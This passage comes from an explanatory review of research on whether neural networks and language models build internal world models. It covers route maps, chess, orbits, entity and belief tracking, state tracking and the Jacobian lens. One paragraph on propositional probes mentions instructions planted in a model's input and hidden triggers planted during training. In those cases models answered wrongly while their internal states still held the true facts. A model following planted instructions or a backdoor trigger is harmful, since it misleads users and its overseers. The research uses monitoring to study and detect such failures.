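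Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the routes implied. They asked the random-walk network, the best of the three, for 6,400 routes between randomly chosen intersections, and about a fifth of the routes were invalid. Their algorithm kept every intersection in its true place and added a false street only when a route needed one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that set off eastwards, and flyovers crossing other streets. When they put the same proportion of random errors into correct routes, the map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone don't explain the network's mistakes. But the researchers constructed this map from the routes. Nobody found such a map inside the network, and there may be no single map that fits its routes.

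The random-walk results are the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of this study. The network trained on random walks had perfect distinction recall and handled detours well until they became very frequent. The other two networks probably did worse because shortest routes contain few turns that are legal but pointless. Balogh and Jelasity make the same point about chess, where a network trained on good games cannot tell illegal moves from bad ones. A network that gives a wasteful turn a probability below 1 per cent may be right about its training data, but Vafa and colleagues' cut-off counts the turn as forbidden. Their test histories were also random walks, which puts the other two networks at a further disadvantage.

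Compression is also a strict measure. The experimenters sampled 30 full continuations after one history, and the pair failed if even one token fell below the cut-off after the other history. A score of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the network confuses half the city. Still, the random-walk network scored 100 per cent when they compared only single next tokens and 50 per cent when they compared full continuations, as one would expect from a model that is good at predicting the next step but worse at tracking its location.

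Part of the failure came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Compression rose to 0.65, and 85 per cent of routes still succeeded with detours at three-quarters of the turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models, which addresses the objection that these networks are small and were trained only on street directions. The language models were given puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. In the compression test, the model judged five further statements after each of two equivalent descriptions, and one disagreement between the two sets of judgements counted as failure. If errors were independent, a model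 that judged 84 per cent of the statements correctly would score 0.21. So GPT-4 may have been a fairly good but inconsistent judge, which is a real fault but a smaller one than readers might infer from the score. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

### Opponents that look for mistakes

Random walks give a better map, but the benefit of random training data is less clear in chess. Balogh and Jelasity tested chess networks against hostile opponents, the strongest of which considered every legal move and chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. This opponent forced an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, but in only about 39 per cent against the one trained on 16 million human games.

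The second network's advantage shrank when games began from strange positions. The opponent succeeded in 67 per cent of games after 20 random opening moves, and in 86 per cent after 60. Even an opponent that moved at random succeeded in 50 per cent of games, up from 11 per cent. Balogh and Jelasity think the network looked reliable because it favours a few good moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. The detours in Manhattan had a similar effect, because the network's good performance there depended on choosing its own route.

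They also noticed that many of their networks suddenly became unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. The rules of chess don't depend on the move number, so a network that used only the board position shouldn't fail there.

This adversarial search avoids the arbitrary cut-off, because a single illegal move proves that the network is wrong. But it can't detect every wrong world model. Both faulty models of the travel card would pass against any opponent, since neither ever ranks an illegal move first. The miscounting model's error shows up only when it treats valid rides as invalid, which the compression test detects.

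### Planets without gravity

The tests so far check a model's predictions in the domain it was trained on. One might also expect a model of the world to help with new questions about that world. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from ellipses, but Newton's law of gravitation also applied to falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

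A network with 109 million weights was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each planet's position recorded at regular intervals. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would explain about 99.8 per cent. But the network's error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's error, so it had learned a great deal about how planets move.

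Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on a larger set of solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions. On five samples, the program found five different laws, all of them nonsense, such as *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

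This test, called an inductive bias probe, measures which patterns a model tends to pick up from limited data. For a finite-state machine, the probe gives each state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tunes the model on 100 labelled histories and checks how the model labels the rest. A model that has learned the states should give the same label to histories that end in the same state. On a line of five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for labelling such histories alike, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running state from token to token, scored 0.78. On Othello, the networks tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Next-move training does the least to teach networks to distinguish such boards.

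One result in the paper favours the networks, though Vafa and colleagues give it little attention. They also trained the Othello transformer to identify which colour had more discs on the board, and it reached 95.6 per cent accuracy. The same network without the earlier training on game moves reached 75.4 per cent. The earlier training had therefore taught the network something about the board that was useful for at least one new task.

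In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) raise one of the two main objections to the orbit result, blaming the way the experiment represented space. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. After training, a linear probe on the token vectors explained only 86 per cent of the variation in true position, and a network that represents distance imprecisely cannot compute 1/*r*² accurately.

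Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in their own networks and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. When a network was given only the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With 100 positions, the R² for force was about 0.9, but a probe could now recover the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998. This Keplerian network predicted distant positions better than the Newtonian one given two positions. Its world model is hard to call wrong, since the ellipse does describe the orbit, but it is the wrong model for questions about force. The experimenters also had to know in advance that Newton's laws need only two positions, and their task was simpler than the original, with the same solar mass in every system.

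In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may destroy the representation that the experimenter is looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with linear probes on the frozen network. The probes recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, even for solar systems outside the training range, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. In the deeper layers, fine-tuning had discarded information about speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and kept only the constant masses. This fits the strange formulas that Vafa and colleagues found, three of which depend only on a mass.

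So the failure after fine-tuning does not show that the network lacked information about force. But the successful probes don't show that it had discovered gravity, either. Over a short time step Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration is roughly

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (Δ*t*)².

A linear probe can therefore approximate the force vector in any network that represents all three positions, even if the network hasn't learned how force depends on distance. If ordinary fine-tuning erases the information, the network can't easily use it for a new task, so it still fails the standard for an explicit world model, which requires reuse.

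Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test, without fine-tuning, on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts gave them 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor, although all three had certainly read about Newton's law. The experiment doesn't show whether they failed to recognise the quantity or recognised it but failed to carry out hundreds of calculations in text, and all three models are now old.

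### Training a network to look further ahead

If next-token training leaves a model with unclear representations of states, an obvious remedy is to train it to predict more of the future. Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict several upcoming tokens at once from each position, and engineers remove the extra outputs after training. This pushes the network to represent two histories with the same future in the same way, as compression requires.

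Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show that multi-token prediction has a side effect. They trained a tiny model on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. Two-token prediction also strengthened the link from A to D, which the model had never seen, because C and D both lead to E. On a street map, such a link is an illegal shortcut. In larger networks trained on artificial street maps, predicting four tokens ahead lowered the probability of legal moves from 0.998 to 0.989 when such a shortcut was available. This loss is small at each step but can add up over a route.

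Their fix is to make the network's prediction of a later state match the state it reaches after reading the tokens in between. They tested this on Manhattan's shortest routes, the data that had produced such poor maps. Predicting eight tokens ahead raised compression only from 0.108 to 0.114, within the margin of error. Adding the fix raised it to 0.143, a small gain that still left the network failing the compression test about six times in seven. The share of routes that survived 1 per cent detours also rose slightly, from 69 to 73 per cent. But distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29, so the network had also begun to merge some states that it should have kept apart.

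Teoh and colleagues got better results by changing what the network predicts as well as the data. Their network learns to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if this training succeeds completely, each internal state must contain everything in the history that matters for predicting the future. This is a probabilistic version of the Myhill-Nerode idea. Ordinary next-token training gives no such guarantee, because a transformer can use attention to look up old tokens and so isn't forced to summarise them.

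On the Manhattan random walks, Teoh and colleagues' method raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71. With detours at three-quarters of turns, 95 per cent of routes remained valid, up from 85 per cent. Plain multi-token prediction did just as well on detours, but its compression was 0.64. The advantage was much smaller in ordinary language. When they trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, the best version of their method raised average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent. Those tests are mostly multiple-choice, and a model can often answer them without keeping track of a changing situation, so they may not detect a better world model even if the training produced one.

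## Do large language models keep track of the situation a text describes?

The networks in the last two sections read only game moves or street directions, while a general language model reads ordinary text. Two things could help it predict what comes next. One is general knowledge stored in the weights during training, such as where Paris is or that fire doesn't cool drinks. The other is a record of the current situation, such as who has the keys in this particular story, which can exist only in the activations or the text. Evidence that a model has general knowledge is not evidence that it keeps track of the current situation.

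### Space and plausibility

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found the rough layout of Middle-earth in the word statistics of *The Lord of the Rings*. It also cites Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* as evidence that language models develop structured representations of space and time. Because text itself can contain geographic information, probes for such maps in a model need the usual control on the raw text.

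Tehenan and colleagues studied simpler spatial relations. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found a direction in the activations for each of six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but that proves little, since the sentence names it. More interestingly, in the three dimensions that best captured these directions, opposite relations such as left and right had opposite directions, and the sum of the directions for "above" and "right" pointed almost exactly the same way as the direction for "above and right".

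Some of this neatness comes from looking at only three dimensions. In the full activation space, "in front" and "behind" were nearly perpendicular rather than opposite, and the sums matched the combined relations poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 (1 means the same direction).

The researchers then added one relation's direction to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model named the added relation in 446 of 600 trials. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 5 per cent of trials for "behind". The directions therefore affect the answer. A stronger test would check whether related answers change to match. For example, if the model now answers that the cup is below the table, it should also answer that the table is above the cup. The scenes were static, so the study doesn't show whether the model can follow a moving object.

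Models' general knowledge also covers what can happen. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* describes a 2026 study of sentences in which someone cools a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". Patterns in the models' activations distinguished improbable events from impossible ones with about 85 per cent accuracy. When the people surveyed split evenly over whether an event was impossible or merely improbable, the models' probabilities split about evenly too. The patterns began to appear in models with more than 2 billion weights, which is small by current standards. This knowledge helps a model follow an ordinary story but could mislead it when a story departs from what usually happens.

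### Who has what

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) gave early evidence that language models keep a record of the situation a text describes and update it as the text proceeds. In two older models, linear probes could read the current properties of the things described, and editing the activations changed the text the models produced next. Later research studied how models track which property belongs to which thing.

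Take a text that places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. The weights can supply Paris and Bangkok, but they can't supply the pairing of Alice with France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds matching labels to the two members of each pair. For pair number *k*,

name's activation = *f*(name) + *b*(*k*)

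country's activation = *g*(country) + *c*(*k*)

where *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) are vectors that depend on the pair's number but not on its contents. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by estimating the difference between the first and second labels, averaged over many texts. They added the difference to France's activations and subtracted it from Thailand's. This swapped the two countries' labels without changing the countries themselves. A LLaMA model's accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, as we'd expect if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the names' labels instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets made the labels match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors instead of the label differences barely reduced accuracy.

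Labels from one task also worked in others, and the researchers found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied. The mechanism is closer to an explicit world model than the spatial result is, because researchers can change who has what without changing the people or the things. However, models paired things differently in one question-answering task, so the mechanism isn't universal.

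Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these labels to read out whole facts. Their propositional probes first identify concepts such as "Greg" and "nurse" at individual tokens, then match concepts by the similarity of their labels to produce statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The researchers trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes cover only a fixed list of properties, so they can't read out an arbitrary situation.

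The probes were most informative when models gave wrong answers. Whether the error came from instructions planted in the input, a hidden trigger planted during training, or gender bias, the probes still recovered what the text said. A model can therefore represent that Greg is the nurse and still answer as if Laura were. As with the hidden grid of fruit names, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the situation.

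### What a character believes

A story can also describe several people who know different things. Suppose Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. A reader should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, but "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B answers such questions:

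1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and objects carry marks that record whether each came first or second in the story.
2. By layers 33 to 38, these marks have reached the drinks. "Coffee" now carries the marks of the second character and the second object, along with its own mark as the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the last token receives their marks. Attention finds the drink with matching marks and brings back its mark, "second drink", but not yet the word.
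4. Between layers 52 and 56, another search uses the mark "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each search a lookback. It resembles a pointer in a computer program, which holds the address of a piece of data rather than the data itself.

The best evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In the original story, the first drink mentioned was "beer" and the right answer was "coffee". In a second story with new drinks, the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second story into the original one. When they copied from layers after 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already fetched the word. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", because the activations carried the mark "first drink" and the model looked up that drink in the original story.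 "Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, so this result is hard to explain without something like a pointer.

If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, a further lookback makes information about Carla available for questions about Bob. The experiment used only two characters, so it couldn't establish exactly what information this step retrieves. The researchers used only stories about which the model had answered questions correctly, so their results explain how the model succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

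### When the situation changes

A lookup works well if the facts in a story never change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts in which they do change. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Put the watch into Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". One way to complete the last sentence correctly is to update a record of all the boxes after each instruction.

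Tang and colleagues found no such record. At the last token, linear probes predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with almost 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. But probes for which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30 per cent, where guessing would give about 12. Probes also failed to recover the intermediate contents of a box from the instructions that changed them, or to find earlier states in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the question.

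Probes on single tokens could miss a record spread over many tokens, and the lookback results suggest that models spread information this way. But Tang and colleagues also found a shortcut that no proper update rule would contain. When an instruction removes an object, the model marks the object as removed without tying the mark to a box. The mark then makes the model less likely to list that object in any box. The standard test can't detect this shortcut because each object appears in only one box.

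The researchers therefore wrote three tests in which the shortcut should fail. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly left the object out.

| Test | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; remove the hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; remove the pill from Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

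Erasing the mark at a single layer brought the object back in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two tests. The larger model did better throughout and almost never failed the third test. Both models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without written reasoning.

### Five objects and four swaps

Instructions that name each object make this shortcut possible. The task is harder when they name only positions. Suppose five objects stand in a row and someone makes four swaps:

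| Swap | Positions | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 4 | D B C A E |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | D B A C E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | D B A E C |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | B D A E C |

A's final position depends on more than one instruction. The second swap moves A to position 3 only because the first put it in position 4. Working through the list takes one step per swap, which is a problem for a network with a fixed number of layers.

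In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models on sequences of 100 such rearrangements of three or five objects. They found that the models used two algorithms, neither of which goes through the sequence step by step.

The first combines the swaps in a tree. Swaps 1 and 2 together fill the five positions with the objects from positions 4, 2, 1, 3 and 5, in that order. Swaps 3 and 4 together fill them from positions 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The network can work out both rearrangements at the same time, because neither depends on which objects are in the row. It then combines them into one that fills the row from positions 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3, which turns ABCDE into BDAEC. Each round doubles the number of swaps that one rearrangement covers, so 100 swaps need seven rounds.

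The second algorithm first rules out half the possible orders using parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. An even number of swaps can reach only 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and an odd number can reach only the other 60. Four is even, so the network can rule out the orders that need an odd number of swaps, including DBAEC, the answer one would get by forgetting the last swap. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the swaps, so a few early layers can compute it for the whole sequence. The network then uses a tree-like procedure to choose among the remaining 60 orders.

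Probes and causal interventions supported this account. Deeper layers solved exponentially longer sequences, as expected if the networks used a tree, and in networks of the second kind a probe could read the parity in early layers. The order of the training examples could determine which algorithm a network learned. Networks that used only the tree usually did better on longer sequences. But both kinds became much less accurate beyond some length, usually close to that of their training sequences. Neither had therefore learned a procedure that works for any number of swaps.

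In both cases the network mostly stores how a stretch of instructions rearranges the row, rather than the row's order after each instruction. That still counts as tracking, because it gives the right final order without a separate rule for each sequence of instructions. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use these algorithms on ordinary text. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that models don't use them when the text names every object.

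### Learning the rules of a domain

To follow a changing situation, a model also needs the rules that govern the changes. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) tested whether a language model learns these rules from examples of plans. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 on two domains. In Blocksworld, an arm moves one block at a time to build a given stack, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In Logistics, aeroplanes deliver packages. After fine-tuning on actions alone, the models solved about 99 per cent of new problems of the same size.

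Probes could distinguish valid next actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the facts of the situation was much less consistent. They detected perfectly whether the arm was empty, but did poorly at identifying which block was on which. The poor result is odd because whether the arm may take one block off another depends on how the blocks are stacked. The models may store this information in a form that linear probes can't read. Emami and colleagues also suggest that the probes' training data may have had too few examples in which a given block was on another.

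They then checked whether the models gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. Models trained on random walks did so in about 81 per cent of plans, compared with 29 per cent for models trained on random walks that never returned to an earlier state and 9 per cent for models trained on optimal plans. As with the shortest routes in Manhattan, training on optimal plans teaches a model to give legal but pointless actions a low probability. The 9 per cent figure therefore understates what the model represents, as the successful probes confirm.

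A good score on this test did not carry over to larger problems. The models were trained on problems with three to five blocks. With six, the models trained on plain random walks reached none of their goals, while those trained on non-repeating walks reached 53 per cent and those trained on optimal plans 59 per cent. With ten, the last two figures fell to 0 and 6 per cent. The probes for valid actions still worked, so the models kept information about what the rules allow but couldn't use it to plan. The plain random walks had at most five steps, so longer plans may have caused as much difficulty as extra blocks.

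### Language models as simulators

A model that has learned how a situation changes should be able to simulate it by predicting what happens after each action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Word to World*, using text environments that included household tasks, science experiments, adventure games and a shopping site. The first two rows of the table show how often a model's predicted next state exactly matched the real one.

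| | Household | Science | Adventure | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |
| Consistency ratio, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The last row measures whole tasks. An AI agent carries out a task inside the simulator, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in the real environment.

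Small errors can build up over a long run. If errors were independent, a simulator that gets 98.6 per cent of steps right would complete 30 steps without an error about 65 per cent of the time. At 79.1 per cent, it would complete ten steps without an error only about 10 per cent of the time. The measured ratios are much better than this, probably because many mismatches are harmless. For example, a description can be worded differently and still lead the agent to the right action.

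Errors did more damage on the shopping site, where the simulator has to make up search results for a huge range of products. When Li, Wang and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the ratio for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

The successes depended on favourable conditions. In the household and science environments, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, so it didn't have to predict what was in a closed drawer. About 20,000 recorded runs were enough for the household, science and adventure environments, whereas the shopping simulator kept improving up to about 70,000. New room layouts reduced the simulator's performance only slightly in the household tasks.

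Unfamiliar behaviour was a bigger problem. When the researchers trained the science simulator only on runs by GPT-4o, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. It rose to 0.81 when they trained the simulator on the same number of runs from four different agents. Weaker agents try odd actions, and runs by one competent agent contain few examples of what those actions do.

Even an imperfect simulator can be useful. Letting the GPT-4o agent simulate a purchase up to ten times before making it raised its success rate on the shopping site from 29.4 to 34.9 per cent.

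### Length, type of change and format

The best current evidence on where tracking fails comes from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Its benchmark, StateBench, contains sequences of up to 64,000 changes to a set of variables, at four levels of difficulty:

- The value never changes, as in *x* = 4.
- A new value replaces the old one, as in *x* = 4 and later *x* = 2.
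- The new value depends on the old one, as in *x* = *x* + 5.
- Two variables exchange values, as in the five-object example.

At the first two levels of the benchmark, a model can find the last statement about a variable and ignore everything before it. At the other two, an early change can affect the final answer through every later step. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 all did well on the first two levels, even on long inputs. On the last two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, because the same models handled equally long lists of simple replacements.

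Two smaller models, each with 7 billion weights, got about 90 per cent of simple replacements right but were at chance on exchanges at every length tested. Models did much better when the sequences were written in the style of a common long-context test than when they were written as changes to named spreadsheet cells, though the underlying problem was the same. A model with a general record of variables and a general rule for updating them shouldn't be so sensitive to what the variables are called.

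Few stories contain thousands of exchanges, so these failures matter more for computer programs than for fiction. The StateBench paper counted the steps in short Python programs where changing a variable's value could change the final output. Many programs had very few such steps, but another large group had a great many, much like the benchmark's two harder levels.

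## What does a model reason with inside a single forward pass?

Some questions with one-word answers take two steps to work out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve its number of legs. The text never mentions a spider, so if the model does this without written reasoning, both steps have to happen in one forward pass, and "spider" can be represented only in the activations. Alternatively, the model may have learned a direct link from "legs" and "spins webs" to "8", with no intermediate step.

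*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found early evidence of intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its activations represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activations with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also planned rhymes, and its activations represented "rabbit" before it began a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed that word, the line ended in "habit" instead.

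These findings came from tracing one prompt at a time. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues looked for a common format in which a model holds such intermediate results, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

Suppose an experimenter nudges the activations at some layer in some direction. Which words does the model become more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text? For a very small nudge, the effect on the last layer is proportional to the size of the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues computed an average Jacobian:

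*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), over all prompts, all positions *t* and all *t′* ≥ *t*

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position *t*, and *h*(final, *t′*) is the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read an activation *h*, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step:

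lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ)*h*))

"Norm" rescales the vector, the matrix *W* gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output. Each token also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector.

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts helps separate a concept from how the model uses it in any one text. In the sentence about webs, strengthening the spider activation makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from that sentence alone would link the spider direction to "8". In other texts the same direction has other effects, but it promotes "spider" most consistently. Averaging keeps that effect and mostly cancels the others.

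Including later positions also helps, since a model may use a concept long before mentioning it. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the older logit lens to these later positions. The logit lens applies the output step directly to the activation, and its readouts make little sense in earlier layers. Another older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output. On a question whose hidden steps led from Mars to its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

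A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce any activation. But only about 25 of these vectors are typically active above chance at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in actual activations.

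The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100, whatever the network's real depth. Before about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise, either because the J-space is empty there or because the lens doesn't work that far from the output. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the readouts contain concepts related to the task. In the last few layers, they mostly show the next word.

### From spider to ant

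When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the sentence about webs, "spider" appeared in the readout at the middle layers. To test whether the model used this representation, the researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, then swapped the two values at every token position and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, replacing the hidden concept with a random alternative from the same category. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

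A swap could succeed without any intermediate step if the "spider" vector happened to contain some of the direction for "8". Nanda considers a subtler possibility, that a model might add a general Frenchness to a "capital city" direction to get Paris, without using France as an intermediate step. In either case, swapping the hidden concept and swapping the answer should start to work at about the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which suggests the model represented the spider before it computed the number of legs.

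The J-lens vectors might still be just one of several places where the model keeps the concept. To check, Gurnee and colleagues found each concept's direction without the lens, by averaging the activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They then split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. The table shows the results of swapping each part on 90 questions.

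| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28 per cent. When the researchers change only the remainder, later layers can compute the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. Blocking this route removes most of the effect. The model therefore relies mainly on the small part of the activation that the lens picks out to answer these questions.

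When Nanda and two students tried many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from China, the results were less clear. Swaps changed answers to two-step questions, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were linearly related. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or because the team made mistakes. Nanda still finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results overwhelming, but the best evidence that they are separate steps comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

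### Several steps in order

A longer calculation shows the order of the steps. Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The sum in brackets, 21, reached the top of the readout around layer 71. The product, 42, followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

The researchers checked this order with a method that doesn't use the lens. They averaged activations over many prompts to estimate the difference between two values of an intermediate result, then added that difference at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, and replacing 42 changed it only around layer 79. They could replace the final answer only in the last few layers.

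Sonnet 4.5's J-space contained "doubled", and swapping this for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result there.

The lens also shows plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the readout at the start of the next line contained "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme affected the word before it.

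In another prompt, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It had to decide silently whether to repeat its choice, then answer with one letter. The readout at the end of the prompt contained "repeat" or "switch" as appropriate, and swapping them reversed the model's choice in both directions. Nanda finds this case especially convincing because neither word is a plausible next token at that point.

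### One concept, many uses

The clearest example of reuse in Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), is a swap of France for China. When the researchers made the same swap in prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency, the model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap should have affected at most one of the answers.

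The full results are more uneven. Gurnee and colleagues tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap changed the answer as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words.

Most of the failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space to begin with. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent a number with a different direction from the one the lens finds for the corresponding word. An explicit world model needs variables that different tasks can share, and so far the J-space clearly provides them only for countries.

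The network's weights also favour the J-space. In the middle layers, the multi-layer perceptrons amplified J-lens vectors by up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small group of attention heads specialised in copying J-space contents from one token position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1 per cent of these heads, the readout kept 67 per cent of its top 25 words at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off random heads. But the model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions.

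### What works without the J-space

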